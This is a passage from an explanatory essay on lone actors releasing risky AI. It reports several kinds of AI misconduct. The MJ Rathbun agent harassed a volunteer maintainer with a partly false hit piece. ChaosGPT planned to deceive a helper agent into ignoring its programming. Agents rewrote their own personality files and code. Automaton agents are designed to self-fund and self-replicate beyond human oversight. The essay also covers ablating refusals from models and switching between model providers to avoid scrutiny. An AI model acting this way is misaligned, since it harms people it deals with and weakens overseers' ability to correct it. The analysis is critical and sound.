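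One person's decision not to publish an edited model can matter more when the original is less popular. Young, a university researcher, published most of the edited models from the study and justified this by pointing out that comparable ones were already available. That was true for nine of the ten original models, but Young found no earlier public version of the tenth, OLMo-2-32B, altered by ablation. Young released edited versions of it anyway, behind a form that records who asks for the files and approves everyone automatically. The argument has some force for the other nine, though Young doesn't claim that the existing versions worked equally well. It can't justify releasing the edited versions of OLMo-2-32B, which apparently had no public equivalent.

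A publisher can't recall a model once someone else has saved a copy. To reach a large audience, a publisher usually needs other people to make compressed copies, which they do without being asked. In its survey, 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one prolific producer's 192 models. Only 24% of producers also make compressed copies, and 10a Labs found no sign that producers coordinate with the people who make them.

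Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, so a few people could have slowed the spread by being more selective. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repositories, but 10a Labs says copies remain in circulation. One person acting alone can make a model permanently available, but how widely it spreads depends partly on the people who copy it, who also decide alone.

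### What the licences allowed

Uncensored models are most often modified versions of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Each family accounts for roughly three in ten uncensored models, according to figures from 10a Labs. Whether the publisher of an uncensored model acted without the original developer's consent depends on which model they modified.

All four Qwen models in Young's study came with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Young reads the licence as permitting people to redistribute versions that no longer refuse requests. Hobbyists who modify those models therefore have Alibaba's consent.

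Meta's terms became stricter over time. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibit uses such as fraud, violence and weapons development, but neither prohibits removing refusals. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) observes that many developers describe safety training as a way to keep a model's output within such rules. Someone who removed that training from Llama 2 therefore made the rules easier to break without necessarily breaking them. However, both policies also forbid users to "allow others" to put the model to a prohibited use, and the wording doesn't settle whether publishing an unrestricted model online does that.

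Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 explicitly bans acting to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Meta's licence makes the policy part of the agreement. The same clause applies to Llama 4. Meta still allows fine-tuning for purposes such as adding a language, if the result complies with the policy. On a plain reading, anyone who publishes an uncensored version of either model breaches Meta's stated terms.

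Google, by contrast, loosened its terms. The Gemma 2 terms forbid attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, while Gemma 4 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Because of the older terms, Young withheld five modified versions of Gemma 2 but published those of Gemma 4. This is one of the few documented cases of someone deciding not to release a finished uncensored model, and the reason was doubt about permission, not a judgment that the model was too dangerous. Other people had already uploaded ablated versions of the same Gemma 2 model despite the terms.

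Licences don't seem to determine which models hobbyists choose, either. Chinese models rose from 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide use, and Llama remained popular despite its stricter terms.

Even the most permissive licence covers only the developer's consent. Hartford's warning that users are responsible for what they do is similarly limited. It may divide blame fairly between him and the people who download his models, but a pensioner defrauded using one of them had no part in that arrangement.

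## Launching self-directed agents: ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun

Other people decide what to do with an uncensored model once it is published, but a self-directed agent makes most of the decisions itself after launch, including some its operator never thought about. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on OpenClaw, describes a user who said his own agent had woken him with a phone call. He said the agent had registered a phone number and connected itself to a voice service without instructions, then waited until morning to call.

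That user was only surprised, but an agent with the same freedom can also do things to strangers that its operator would never have approved. An operator who starts an agent and leaves it unsupervised accepts every decision it will make, and even rare mistakes become likely if it runs for long enough. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary figure, that one in a thousand of its decisions harms somebody. If it makes one decision every half hour, it has about a 5% chance of harming someone in a day and a 76% chance in a month.

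An agent's assigned goal can be a poor predictor of what it does. In April 2023 an anonymous operator told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, but it achieved almost nothing. In February 2026 another anonymous operator set up MJ Rathbun to fix bugs in scientific software, but it publicly attacked a volunteer who had turned down its code.

### What ChaosGPT did

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, which Richards had put on GitHub days earlier. Auto-GPT could prompt its user to approve each action, but it also had a "continuous mode" that skipped the approvals. ChaosGPT's operator switched this mode on despite a warning, reported by The Quint, that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

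The program's five goals were to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. The operator also gave it the character of a power-hungry, manipulative AI, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It could browse the web, read and write files, run code and send requests to other agents.

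On 5 April 2023 a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video, about 25 minutes long, of the program at work. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the program first planned to find the most destructive weapons available and work out how to use them. It searched Google and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then started a helper agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. The helper replied that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

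ChaosGPT also posted twice on Twitter. One post asked what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and the other called for the elimination of human beings. When Vice reported on the experiment, the account had 19 followers and the two posts were the experiment's only effect on the outside world.

Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, recorded over 119,000 views of the video in a week. In a second video, the program generated text stating that it lacked the power and resources to destroy humanity and would work on manipulation instead. The plan was to answer comments on its posts, research manipulation techniques and win supporters, all by legal means. One post stated that the masses are easily swayed, with the hashtags "TeamChaos" and "Domination".

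By then the account had about 2,600 followers, according to Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*. It had about 10,000 when Dupré looked at it for *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*. She thought most of them were onlookers and found far more mockery than praise in the comments. The growth probably came more from press coverage than from any skill at manipulation.

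### Which model it ran on, and how it ended

Reports disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says GPT-3.5. Fox News describes Auto-GPT as a showcase for GPT-4, and a user in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, said the program ran mostly on GPT-4. Another user there mentioned helpers running on GPT-3.5. ChaosGPT most likely used GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 helpers, since Auto-GPT usually worked that way. This would also explain the confusion, because Vice mentions GPT-3.5 only in connection with the helper. Nobody has confirmed this, and the operator's description of the video, as Know Your Meme summarises it, says only that the program used OpenAI's official API.

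Either way, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have cut the program off. The model also still had its safety training. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause disasters, says the project bypassed the model's safety filters. The press reports describe nothing more elaborate than a character and a list of goals. The main model followed them, but the helper refused to take part.

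The end of the experiment is poorly documented. One user in the forum thread said Twitter had banned the account. Another asked whether the program was still running and believed its memory would vanish when someone switched off the laptop. Neither claimed to know the operator. If the ban happened, Twitter closed the agent's main channel to the public without the operator's help.

### Whether an attempt that can't succeed is a lone act

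ChaosGPT's posts reached people who had not agreed to the launch, but the posts were easy to ignore. The program was far from capable of achieving its goal of destroying humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls ChaosGPT merely a warning, because it could not carry out long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

One user in the *ChaosGPT* thread wanted the program shut down immediately, arguing that even the slightest chance of destroying the world was too great. Others replied that it was a joke, that passwords protect most critical systems, and that the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker. One recalled that OpenAI had already tested GPT-4's hacking and found it worse than a human professional's.

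The people who replied were right about ChaosGPT, though the program's failure doesn't prove it. The launch should be judged by how dangerous it looked beforehand, and the operator had good reason to expect that not much would happen. OpenAI was already selling access to the same models, and Auto-GPT added little beyond a loop, some memory and a web browser. The launch was therefore a stunt, and the operator's decision to act alone affected strangers only by putting the program's posts in their feeds.

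This defence stops working as models improve. People who repeat the stunt with each new model because the last attempt was harmless are relying on evidence from an older model, and they may not learn that the new one is dangerous until after they have launched it. Anyone with a laptop and an account could have run ChaosGPT, so whoever was most confident that another attempt would fail would decide whether to make it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that more advanced agents could cause mass destruction even if nobody told them to harm anyone.

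### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, he wanted to control his computer by messaging it from his phone. He first called the program Clawdbot. After Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, raised a trademark concern, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, and within three days he changed the name again to OpenClaw. *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days, and says that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run their agents on around the clock.

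Each OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md, which describes its personality in plain English. The standard version describes the agent as "becoming someone" and includes an invitation for it to update the file as it learns who it is. Both the operator and the agent can edit the file. An operator may therefore let the agent choose its next step and also rewrite some of the instructions that guide its choices.

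Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site on which only OpenClaw agents are supposed to post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 and said that his own agent had written all the code. Within days, its claimed membership was well over a million agents. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz then found that these belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site had no effective limit on registrations, so a single agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts. Posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion or threatened humanity made news around the world. MJ Rathbun's operator said that the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on.

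### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and the maintainers review each proposal. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the proposal.

Shambaugh had two reasons for rejecting the change. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new contribution, to spare its volunteers extra work, and he had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, he says he spent longer writing up the problem than it would have taken him to fix it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having,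 so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, in which it accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and told him, "Judge the code, not the coder." It had searched his earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Some of the article's claims were false. The agent later published an apology but left the article online.

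Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its article but not to his reply. He had the time and knowledge to write that reply the same day. He also recognised at once that the author was a program, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come after him. He pointed out that the next target might have none of these advantages.

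### What the operator had set up

For six days after the attack, nobody claimed the agent. Then its operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the launch as a "social experiment". According to Shambaugh, the operator said the agent's main task was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator had told it to set its own reminders for checking messages, finding new projects and responding to people, and to blog often about its work so that the operator could follow along without receiving messages.

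The isolation protected the operator but not the strangers the agent dealt with. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each company could still have refused requests, but it would have had less evidence for doing so.

The operator supervised the agent through occasional messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement as posted includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that the operator left out a "not".

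The operator also published the agent's personality file, which replaced the phrase "becoming someone" with a description of the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". The agent was instructed to have strong opinions, push back against humans who tried to intimidate it, and never stand down when it was right. The only firm rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to trick it out of its safety training, and he found no sign of such tricks. A commentator he quotes calls the configuration very tame.

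The operator may not have written all of it. Several lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like a language model's writing. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared. If the agent added them, the operator had also let it set its own temperament, perhaps without noticing.

After the attack, the agent reported that people were reacting badly. The operator told it to act more professionally and otherwise left it running. It kept proposing changes to other projects until Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account stopped being active around then. The operator never explained why they hadn't shut it down sooner. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

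The operator still had control of the agent during these six days. They could say that they had not foreseen the attack, but once it had happened they knew what the agent had done to a named person, and they could have stopped it at any time. According to a comment from the agent's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, though the operator could also have shut it down.

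### Who decided on the attack

The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) lists the event under a heading that says the agent "allegedly" published the post. The caution is reasonable, because the only people who could know are the operator and anyone the operator has told. Shambaugh gives his own odds:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. The operator may have made the personality file combative, or the agent may have edited it in that direction, and Shambaugh thinks a mixture is most likely.
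- 20% that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and approved it.
- 5% that there was no agent, and a person wrote the article or produced it in an ordinary chat session.

GitHub records are strong evidence against the last of these. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into this period. The agent's long posts followed one another faster than a person could have researched and written them. They also read like typical AI prose, unlike the operator's rambling and misspelled statement.

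Those records are much weaker evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack. An agent acting on orders would have worked just as fast, in the same style and through the same nights, and a single private message during the 59 hours would have left no trace on GitHub. The remaining evidence is softer. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble, and comments from its account said that guidance came only after the incident. But the operator is anonymous, has released no private logs and has an obvious interest in blaming the software. Shambaugh, who studied the case closely, put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own and 20% that the operator ordered the attack. Those odds are fair, but a reader who trusts the operator less could reasonably put the second much higher.

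Others were also unsure whether the agent had acted on its own. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case on 12 February, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that a person could easily prompt one to do it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog found the attack so different in tone from the agent's other posts that they suspected a person was role-playing through the agent.

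Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think. Either somebody has a cheap and untraceable tool for harassment, or a program attacked a person who obstructed it, and he finds neither reassuring. He is probably right as far as future victims are concerned, but the answer matters a great deal for judging the operator. A person who orders an attack means harm, so the unilateralist's curse, which concerns well-meaning people, does not apply. If the operator gave no order, their mistakes were launching the agent carelessly and failing to act for six days.

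### Did humans write half of Moltbook?

Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), as evidence that a person might have been posing as an agent. He says it estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, but the study's actual finding is much narrower.

Its researchers measured how evenly each account spaced its posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Moltbook instructed agents to check the site no more than once every four hours, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompts from a person should make the timing irregular. The researchers classed the 15.3% of accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

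The 54.8% figure is a share of accounts, so it doesn't directly measure the share of activity. It also excludes the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times, so it represents about 5,400 of the remaining 9,838. The "human-influenced" label includes real agents whose owners occasionally suggest a topic, which is quite different from a human posing as an agent.

Irregular timing is also poor evidence of a human. Agents can reply whenever somebody mentions them, which makes their timing irregular without any human involvement. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the timing of posts and comments from 100 of the busiest Moltbook accounts and found 99 irregular. Yet their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The busiest accounts may not be typical, but these were plainly automated, and the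 Tsinghua method could have mistaken accounts like them for human-influenced ones.

The Tsinghua researchers had no accounts that they knew to be human-run or autonomous, so they could not check their labels directly. They relied mainly on a shutdown that followed the Wiz discovery, after which owners had to restore their agents' access. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, and the researchers concluded that human-influenced accounts had returned first. But elsewhere they attribute a rise in regular posting over the next few days to autonomous agents resuming before their human operators did. These explanations contradict each other, which weakens the study's main check.

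The study has better evidence about the most alarming posts, anti-human manifestos, which fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, a much steeper drop than for the other themes it tracked. That would make sense if a few people had been prompting the manifestos and did not bother to start again. Some of Moltbook's hostility may therefore have come from operators, as ChaosGPT's did. The study provides little evidence about MJ Rathbun, which acted on a different site and left its own 59-hour record.

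### Judging a launch by what the operator meant

A goal typed into a program is weak evidence of what the operator wants. Futurism found ChaosGPT worrying mainly because of the human motives behind it, but its operator may have only wanted to make an entertaining video, and many viewers took it that way. MJ Rathbun's operator claims to have had good intentions. It's possible that neither operator wished anyone harm, and if so, their intentions can't explain why only one launch had a victim.

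The agents differed in more than their goals. MJ Rathbun used models nearly three years newer, and its job put it in contact with particular people who could say no to it. It also had a blog and a standing instruction to respond without asking. ChaosGPT's operator at least recorded the program as it worked. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and both are famous because something about them was strange. They also don't show that goals are unimportant, since an agent with MJ Rathbun's abilities and ChaosGPT's instructions would be worse than either.

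A careful person could have foreseen that the setup was quite likely to lead to a public quarrel with some maintainer, though not that the target would be Scott Shambaugh. The operator sent an agent to offer code to strangers, some of whom were bound to reject it. Its personality file included an instruction to push back, and nobody reviewed what it published. The rule against being an asshole was a sign of good intentions, but it was only another line of text for the model to interpret, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

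Requiring approval before the agent published anything would have taken the operator a few minutes a day. A commenter on Shambaugh's second post claims to be another OpenClaw agent, whose owner makes it ask before acting externally. If that is true, someone using the same software judged the risk differently, as the curse would predict.

Delegation also makes honest misjudgments more likely, because it is harder for an operator to estimate the value of everything an agent might do than to judge a single act. If that doubles the typical size of people's errors, the chance that at least one person goes ahead in the earlier example of five people judging an act worth −1 rises from 58% to 84%, even though their intentions are just as good. Narrower permissions reduce that chance because the operator has fewer possible actions to judge.

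## Agents that hold their own money: Truth Terminal and Automaton

An autonomous agent with its own money could in principle keep paying for its computing after its operator lost interest or had second thoughts. Two hobbyist projects became famous for seeming to make this possible. Andy Ayrey's chatbot Truth Terminal, which he put on X in 2024, ended up with cryptocurrency worth more than a million dollars. Sigil Wen's Automaton, released in February 2026, is software for agents that must earn enough to pay for their computing or shut down.

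Both projects used cryptocurrency, which needs no bank. A public ledger records how much each wallet contains, and anyone with a wallet's private key, in effect a long secret number, can spend the contents. A program can store and use that number as easily as a person.

An agent can be independent of its operator in some ways and not in others, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

- **Who chooses the actions?** The model may act directly, or a person may pick from what it produces.
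- **Who holds the keys to the money?** A wallet in an agent's name belongs in practice to whoever can use its key.
- **Who pays for the computing?** An agent living on gifts or on its operator's credit card isn't supporting itself.
- **Who can switch the agent off?** For anyone the agent might harm, this matters more than the other three.

### How Truth Terminal began

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. In early 2024 he spent his evenings steering Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, into long conversations about consciousness and other odd subjects. Pirate Wires, an online magazine that profiled him in 2025, reports that he then set two copies of the model to talk to each other endlessly. He published the results on a website, Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the copies made up a religion based on "goatse", an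 obscene photograph notorious on the early internet.

Truth Terminal came out of a programming mistake. Ayrey wanted to fine-tune a model to imitate his own side of these conversations, but his code drew too heavily on the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, so most of the training examples showed him at his most provocative. The model's output was crude, funny and full of references to goatse, and it included messages about not wanting to be deleted. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told the researcher Zarinah Agnew that perhaps 500 megabytes of text had been enough for the fine-tuning. The base model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

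He gave the model an account on X in June or July 2024 (reports differ), and it soon attracted a rich admirer.

### The $50,000 and the GOAT token

On 8 July 2024 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm gave Hartford his grant, posted "FREE @truth_terminal". DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that the bot then posted a list of things it could use, including its own processor, "financial security" and a reward for its creator. According to the Daily Dot, the bot suggested $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security.

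Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth roughly $50,000, to an address the bot had posted. Ayrey had created the wallet, and The Daily Dot couldn't tell whether the agent had any access to it. It described the money as going "to the bot—or to Ayrey". Andreessen later called the payment an unconditional personal research grant to both of them.

An anonymous developer, still unidentified, launched a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on 10 October, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The name came from a phrase in the bot's posts. GOAT was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke and has little use except for trading. The developer tagged Truth Terminal's account, and the bot posted an endorsement.

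Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) traces the spread of a false story that the AI had taken Andreessen's money and launched the coin itself. Ayrey denied it, but the price had already risen sharply. GOAT's market capitalisation, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, reached $300 million within about a week. The Information put it at over $500 million after ten days, and Pirate Wires put its later peak at $1.3 billion. Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025.

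Nobody could have withdrawn sums like these, because a large sale would have pushed the price down. On 20 October the price fell after the bot misspelled "groups", which some traders took as proof that a person was writing the posts. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, GOAT dropped by nearly 60%, to 21 cents, before recovering to 39 cents. Ayrey said the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it imitated what it read. He was probably right, since language models do copy the style of the text they are given. The sell-off also suggests that many buyers had bought the token because they believed no human was involved.

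### How much Ayrey decided

Ayrey said on 21 October that the bot wrote all its own posts and that he put no messages into its prompts (ChainCatcher, *Truth Terminal Founder*, 2024). He had also confirmed to followers that he controlled the account and monitored it in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist". He said he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse photograph.

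Besides deleting posts, he controlled the bot in other ways. Blockworks reported that he approved posts before they went out. He told Agnew that he chose among branches, or alternative continuations of the bot's text, and worked towards the most novel ones. He also told Pirate Wires that there were things he didn't let the bot tweet.

All of this is compatible with his claim that the bot wrote everything, but an editor who picks one draft out of ten still decides what readers see. If one draft in ten is good enough to post, a batch of ten will include at least one good draft 65% of the time. That is more than six times the chance with a single draft, so the account will make the model look more talented than it is.

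Responsibility for the endorsement of GOAT is harder to assign. According to The Information, the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey. That may well be true, but if he was approving its posts at the time, he also allowed the promotion.

Strangers influenced the bot too. After GOAT took off, people created thousands of other memecoins in the bot's honour, sent some of them to its wallet and tweeted at it constantly in the hope of a mention. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bath with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with the crypto world. The filter made the bot less independent of him, but also harder for people selling tokens to manipulate.

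In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) introduced the bot as an autonomous chatbot that produced its content independently. Protos disagreed, noting that Ayrey modified the bot's code and could shut it down at any moment. In its view, Andreessen had knowingly given money to a man, and both men played up the robot for fun. The evidence favors Protos, because Andreessen named Ayrey as a recipient of the grant and Ayrey never hid his control of the account from anyone who asked.

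### From Ayrey's wallet to a foundation

In October 2024 Ayrey said he managed Truth Terminal's wallet and would leave its holdings alone until he had moved them to a trust or similar body with open rules. He disclosed that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000, which he said other people had given him. He said he hadn't traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for trading to be fair.

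Having one man in control was also a weakness. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that somebody in Australia had hacked him, swindled people with worthless tokens and gambled away the proceeds in online casinos.

In January 2025, after a review found him legally responsible for Truth Terminal's assets, Ayrey set up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. Pandey (2025), in *Truth Terminal Foundation*, reports that the foundation can hire staff and buy processors, and that Ayrey wanted the bot to become a "sovereign, independent entity" that year. Human custodians enter into contracts for the bot, and CoinGape describes a council of people Ayrey chose to act as its agents and advocates.

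The foundation may protect the money from thieves, and perhaps from Ayrey. But it only moves control from one person to several, so the bot still can't spend anything unless people agree. The bot could post requests, much as it did to Andreessen, and the custodians could turn them down.

### How Automaton works

On 17 February 2026, Wen announced on X what he called the first AI able to cover its own costs, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argues that models are already clever enough to do a great deal, but are held back because a person still has to log in, hand over credentials or approve a payment whenever a model needs a server or a web address.

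Wen built Automaton mostly from existing parts. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, points out that agents already had wallets, that a standard called x402 let programs pay each other over the web, and that OpenClaw had made it normal for an agent to wake on a timer. Wen combined these with a rule that an agent stops when its money runs out.

According to *Automaton*, Conway Research's own description of the project, a person whom Wen calls the creator gives the agent a name and a first instruction. The program generates a wallet and starts the usual loop of planning, acting and reading the result, but the model also receives its current balance each time. The agent needs no account in a human's name. It rents servers and language models from Wen's service, Conway Cloud, and pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep their value steady.

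The agent's behaviour changes as its balance falls. When it has plenty of money, it uses one of the leading models. When money is short, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops less urgent tasks. Close to zero, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income, and it stops running if the balance reaches zero.

An agent with money to spare can start a copy of itself. The agent rents another server, puts money into a new wallet and writes the copy's first instruction, so no person tells the copy what to do. Agents can also rewrite their own code while they run. The software logs every change, and the creator has the right to inspect the log.

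Wen added three laws that an agent can't edit and every copy inherits. The first forbids harming, deceiving or stealing from people, even if the agent will otherwise run out of money. The second requires the agent to support itself only through honest work that others pay for willingly. The third forbids it to misrepresent itself but lets it keep its strategy secret from strangers.

The laws are much more careful than anything in MJ Rathbun's personality file, but they too are text for a model to interpret. They also bind only the agent, and Wen published the code under a licence that lets anyone change it, so a person can delete the laws and start a version without them.

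Copying makes the laws even less dependable, because the agents that earn the most can make the most copies. Suppose, with arbitrary figures, that one agent in a hundred breaks the rules, earns more by doing so, and passes the habit to its copies. If the rule-breakers increase by 20% a month and the others by 10%, rule-breakers will make up about 19% of all agents after three years, even if nobody designed an agent to be dishonest.

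### Whether the agents paid their way

Two days after the announcement, Wen said in an interview that thousands of his agents were running, checking GitHub for new versions and deciding for themselves whether to upgrade. He also said that $1,000 of server credits ran out within minutes each time he loaded them, and that he had reached the limits on his personal credit cards. A day later, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

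Wen's numbers, if right, are evidence that many people tried the software, but not that the agents earn enough to support themselves. Split among 2,000 agents, $1,000 is 50 cents each. An agent can also keep running without making a profit, because its creator can add money to its balance.

The detail about the credit cards, however, suggests that the agents weren't covering their costs, because their payments should then have covered Wen's bills. He may have been buying capacity in advance and expecting to recover the money from the agents later. Either way, Wen was paying for at least some of the computing himself that week.

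He was deliberately vague about how the agents made money. He mentioned selling software and betting on future events in prediction markets, and said that agents with a profitable method kept it quiet for the same reason human traders do. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but agents that earned nothing would be just as quiet. He said he expected most of them to fail and a few to do very well.

Some of this is checkable because payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone. If Wen published the addresses of a few successful agents, outsiders could look for income from strangers, although they would have trouble telling a customer's payment from a creator's top-up. Without such evidence, it is also hard to tell from a first-week count how many agents lasted, since an agent stops when it runs out of money.

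### How independent each one was

| Question | Truth Terminal | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions? | The model writes the posts, and Ayrey selects, filters and sometimes withholds them | The model, after a first instruction from a person or, for a copy, from another agent |
| Who holds the keys to the money? | Ayrey in 2024, then a foundation run by people | The program, although whoever controls its machine can probably read them |
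| Who pays for the computing? | Probably Ayrey at first, with a grant and gifts of tokens later | The agent, by design. In February 2026 Wen was buying server credits himself |
| Who can switch it off? | Ayrey, and X can suspend its account | Its creator if it runs on their machine, Conway Cloud if it runs there, and in many cases the company whose model it uses |

Truth Terminal had real money but couldn't spend it or post without Ayrey. Automaton's agents have much more freedom in principle, but there is no good evidence that they earned enough money to use that freedom for long.

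They also depend on more companies than Truth Terminal does. Most of the models on Conway Cloud's list, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, run on their makers' servers, and the makers can refuse requests. Truth Terminal's main model is a modified Llama, which Meta can't recall. Conway Cloud can cut off every agent that rents its servers, including copies whose human creator has lost track of them. So Wen, who advertises these agents as needing no human, may have the final say over them.

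Other designs try to close that gap. *Ode to tunnel vision*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, quotes a paper on Spore.fun, where agents must likewise make money and reproduce or face extinction. Spore.fun uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. An agent that kept its private key in one could hold money that its operator couldn't take back, though somebody could still turn the machine off.

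### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain whose wallets Automaton uses, replied to Wen on 19 February 2026, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his main complaint, that the project lengthened the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. By this he meant, roughly, how far an AI can go before people see the results and correct it. He thought that, for now, the extra distance produces "slop", worthless machine-made content, instead of anything that solves people's problems.

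According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Buterin argued that a system that gathers resources and acts with little oversight is more likely to pursue the wrong objective, and that the damage will grow as AI becomes more capable. COAI Research's *Position* connects Automaton with a related worry, gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as machines take over their roles in the economy. Buterin also said that the point of Ethereum was "to set us free", with "us" meaning people.

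His second complaint was that the agents aren't really sovereign, because they rely on large companies for their intelligence. An agent with its own wallet still depends on whoever trained its model and whoever runs the servers.

Buterin's two complaints are consistent, because Automaton can weaken everyday supervision without freeing anybody from the big companies. If a few companies can still cut the agents off, people have more control over them than Wen's slogans suggest, which makes the long feedback distance less dangerous. But a company that can stop an agent may not know that it should. MJ Rathbun's operator could also have stopped the agent, but left it running for six days after it had attacked someone.

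Wen's design includes a kind of feedback, since an agent that nobody pays will stop. An agent can learn from payments what its customers like, but not whether it is harming anyone else. Payment doesn't always reward useful work either. Truth Terminal, the one agent here that certainly became rich, did so because speculators sent it tokens in the hope that it would mention them.

### The case for trying it anyway

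Nader Dabit, a software executive, defended the experiment. In Christopher's summary, he replied that crypto has always relied on experiments, and that most of the builders who advanced it did so by releasing something weird before anyone understood why it mattered. Wen also makes a safety argument. He expects agents to outnumber people eventually, and thinks it is better to develop them in public, where a community can watch, than in private.

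Some lessons seem to require releasing an agent. Ayrey could hardly have predicted that traders would dump a token over a spelling mistake, or that someone would try to threaten a chatbot into advertising. Anyone who gives an agent money in future can learn from both incidents.

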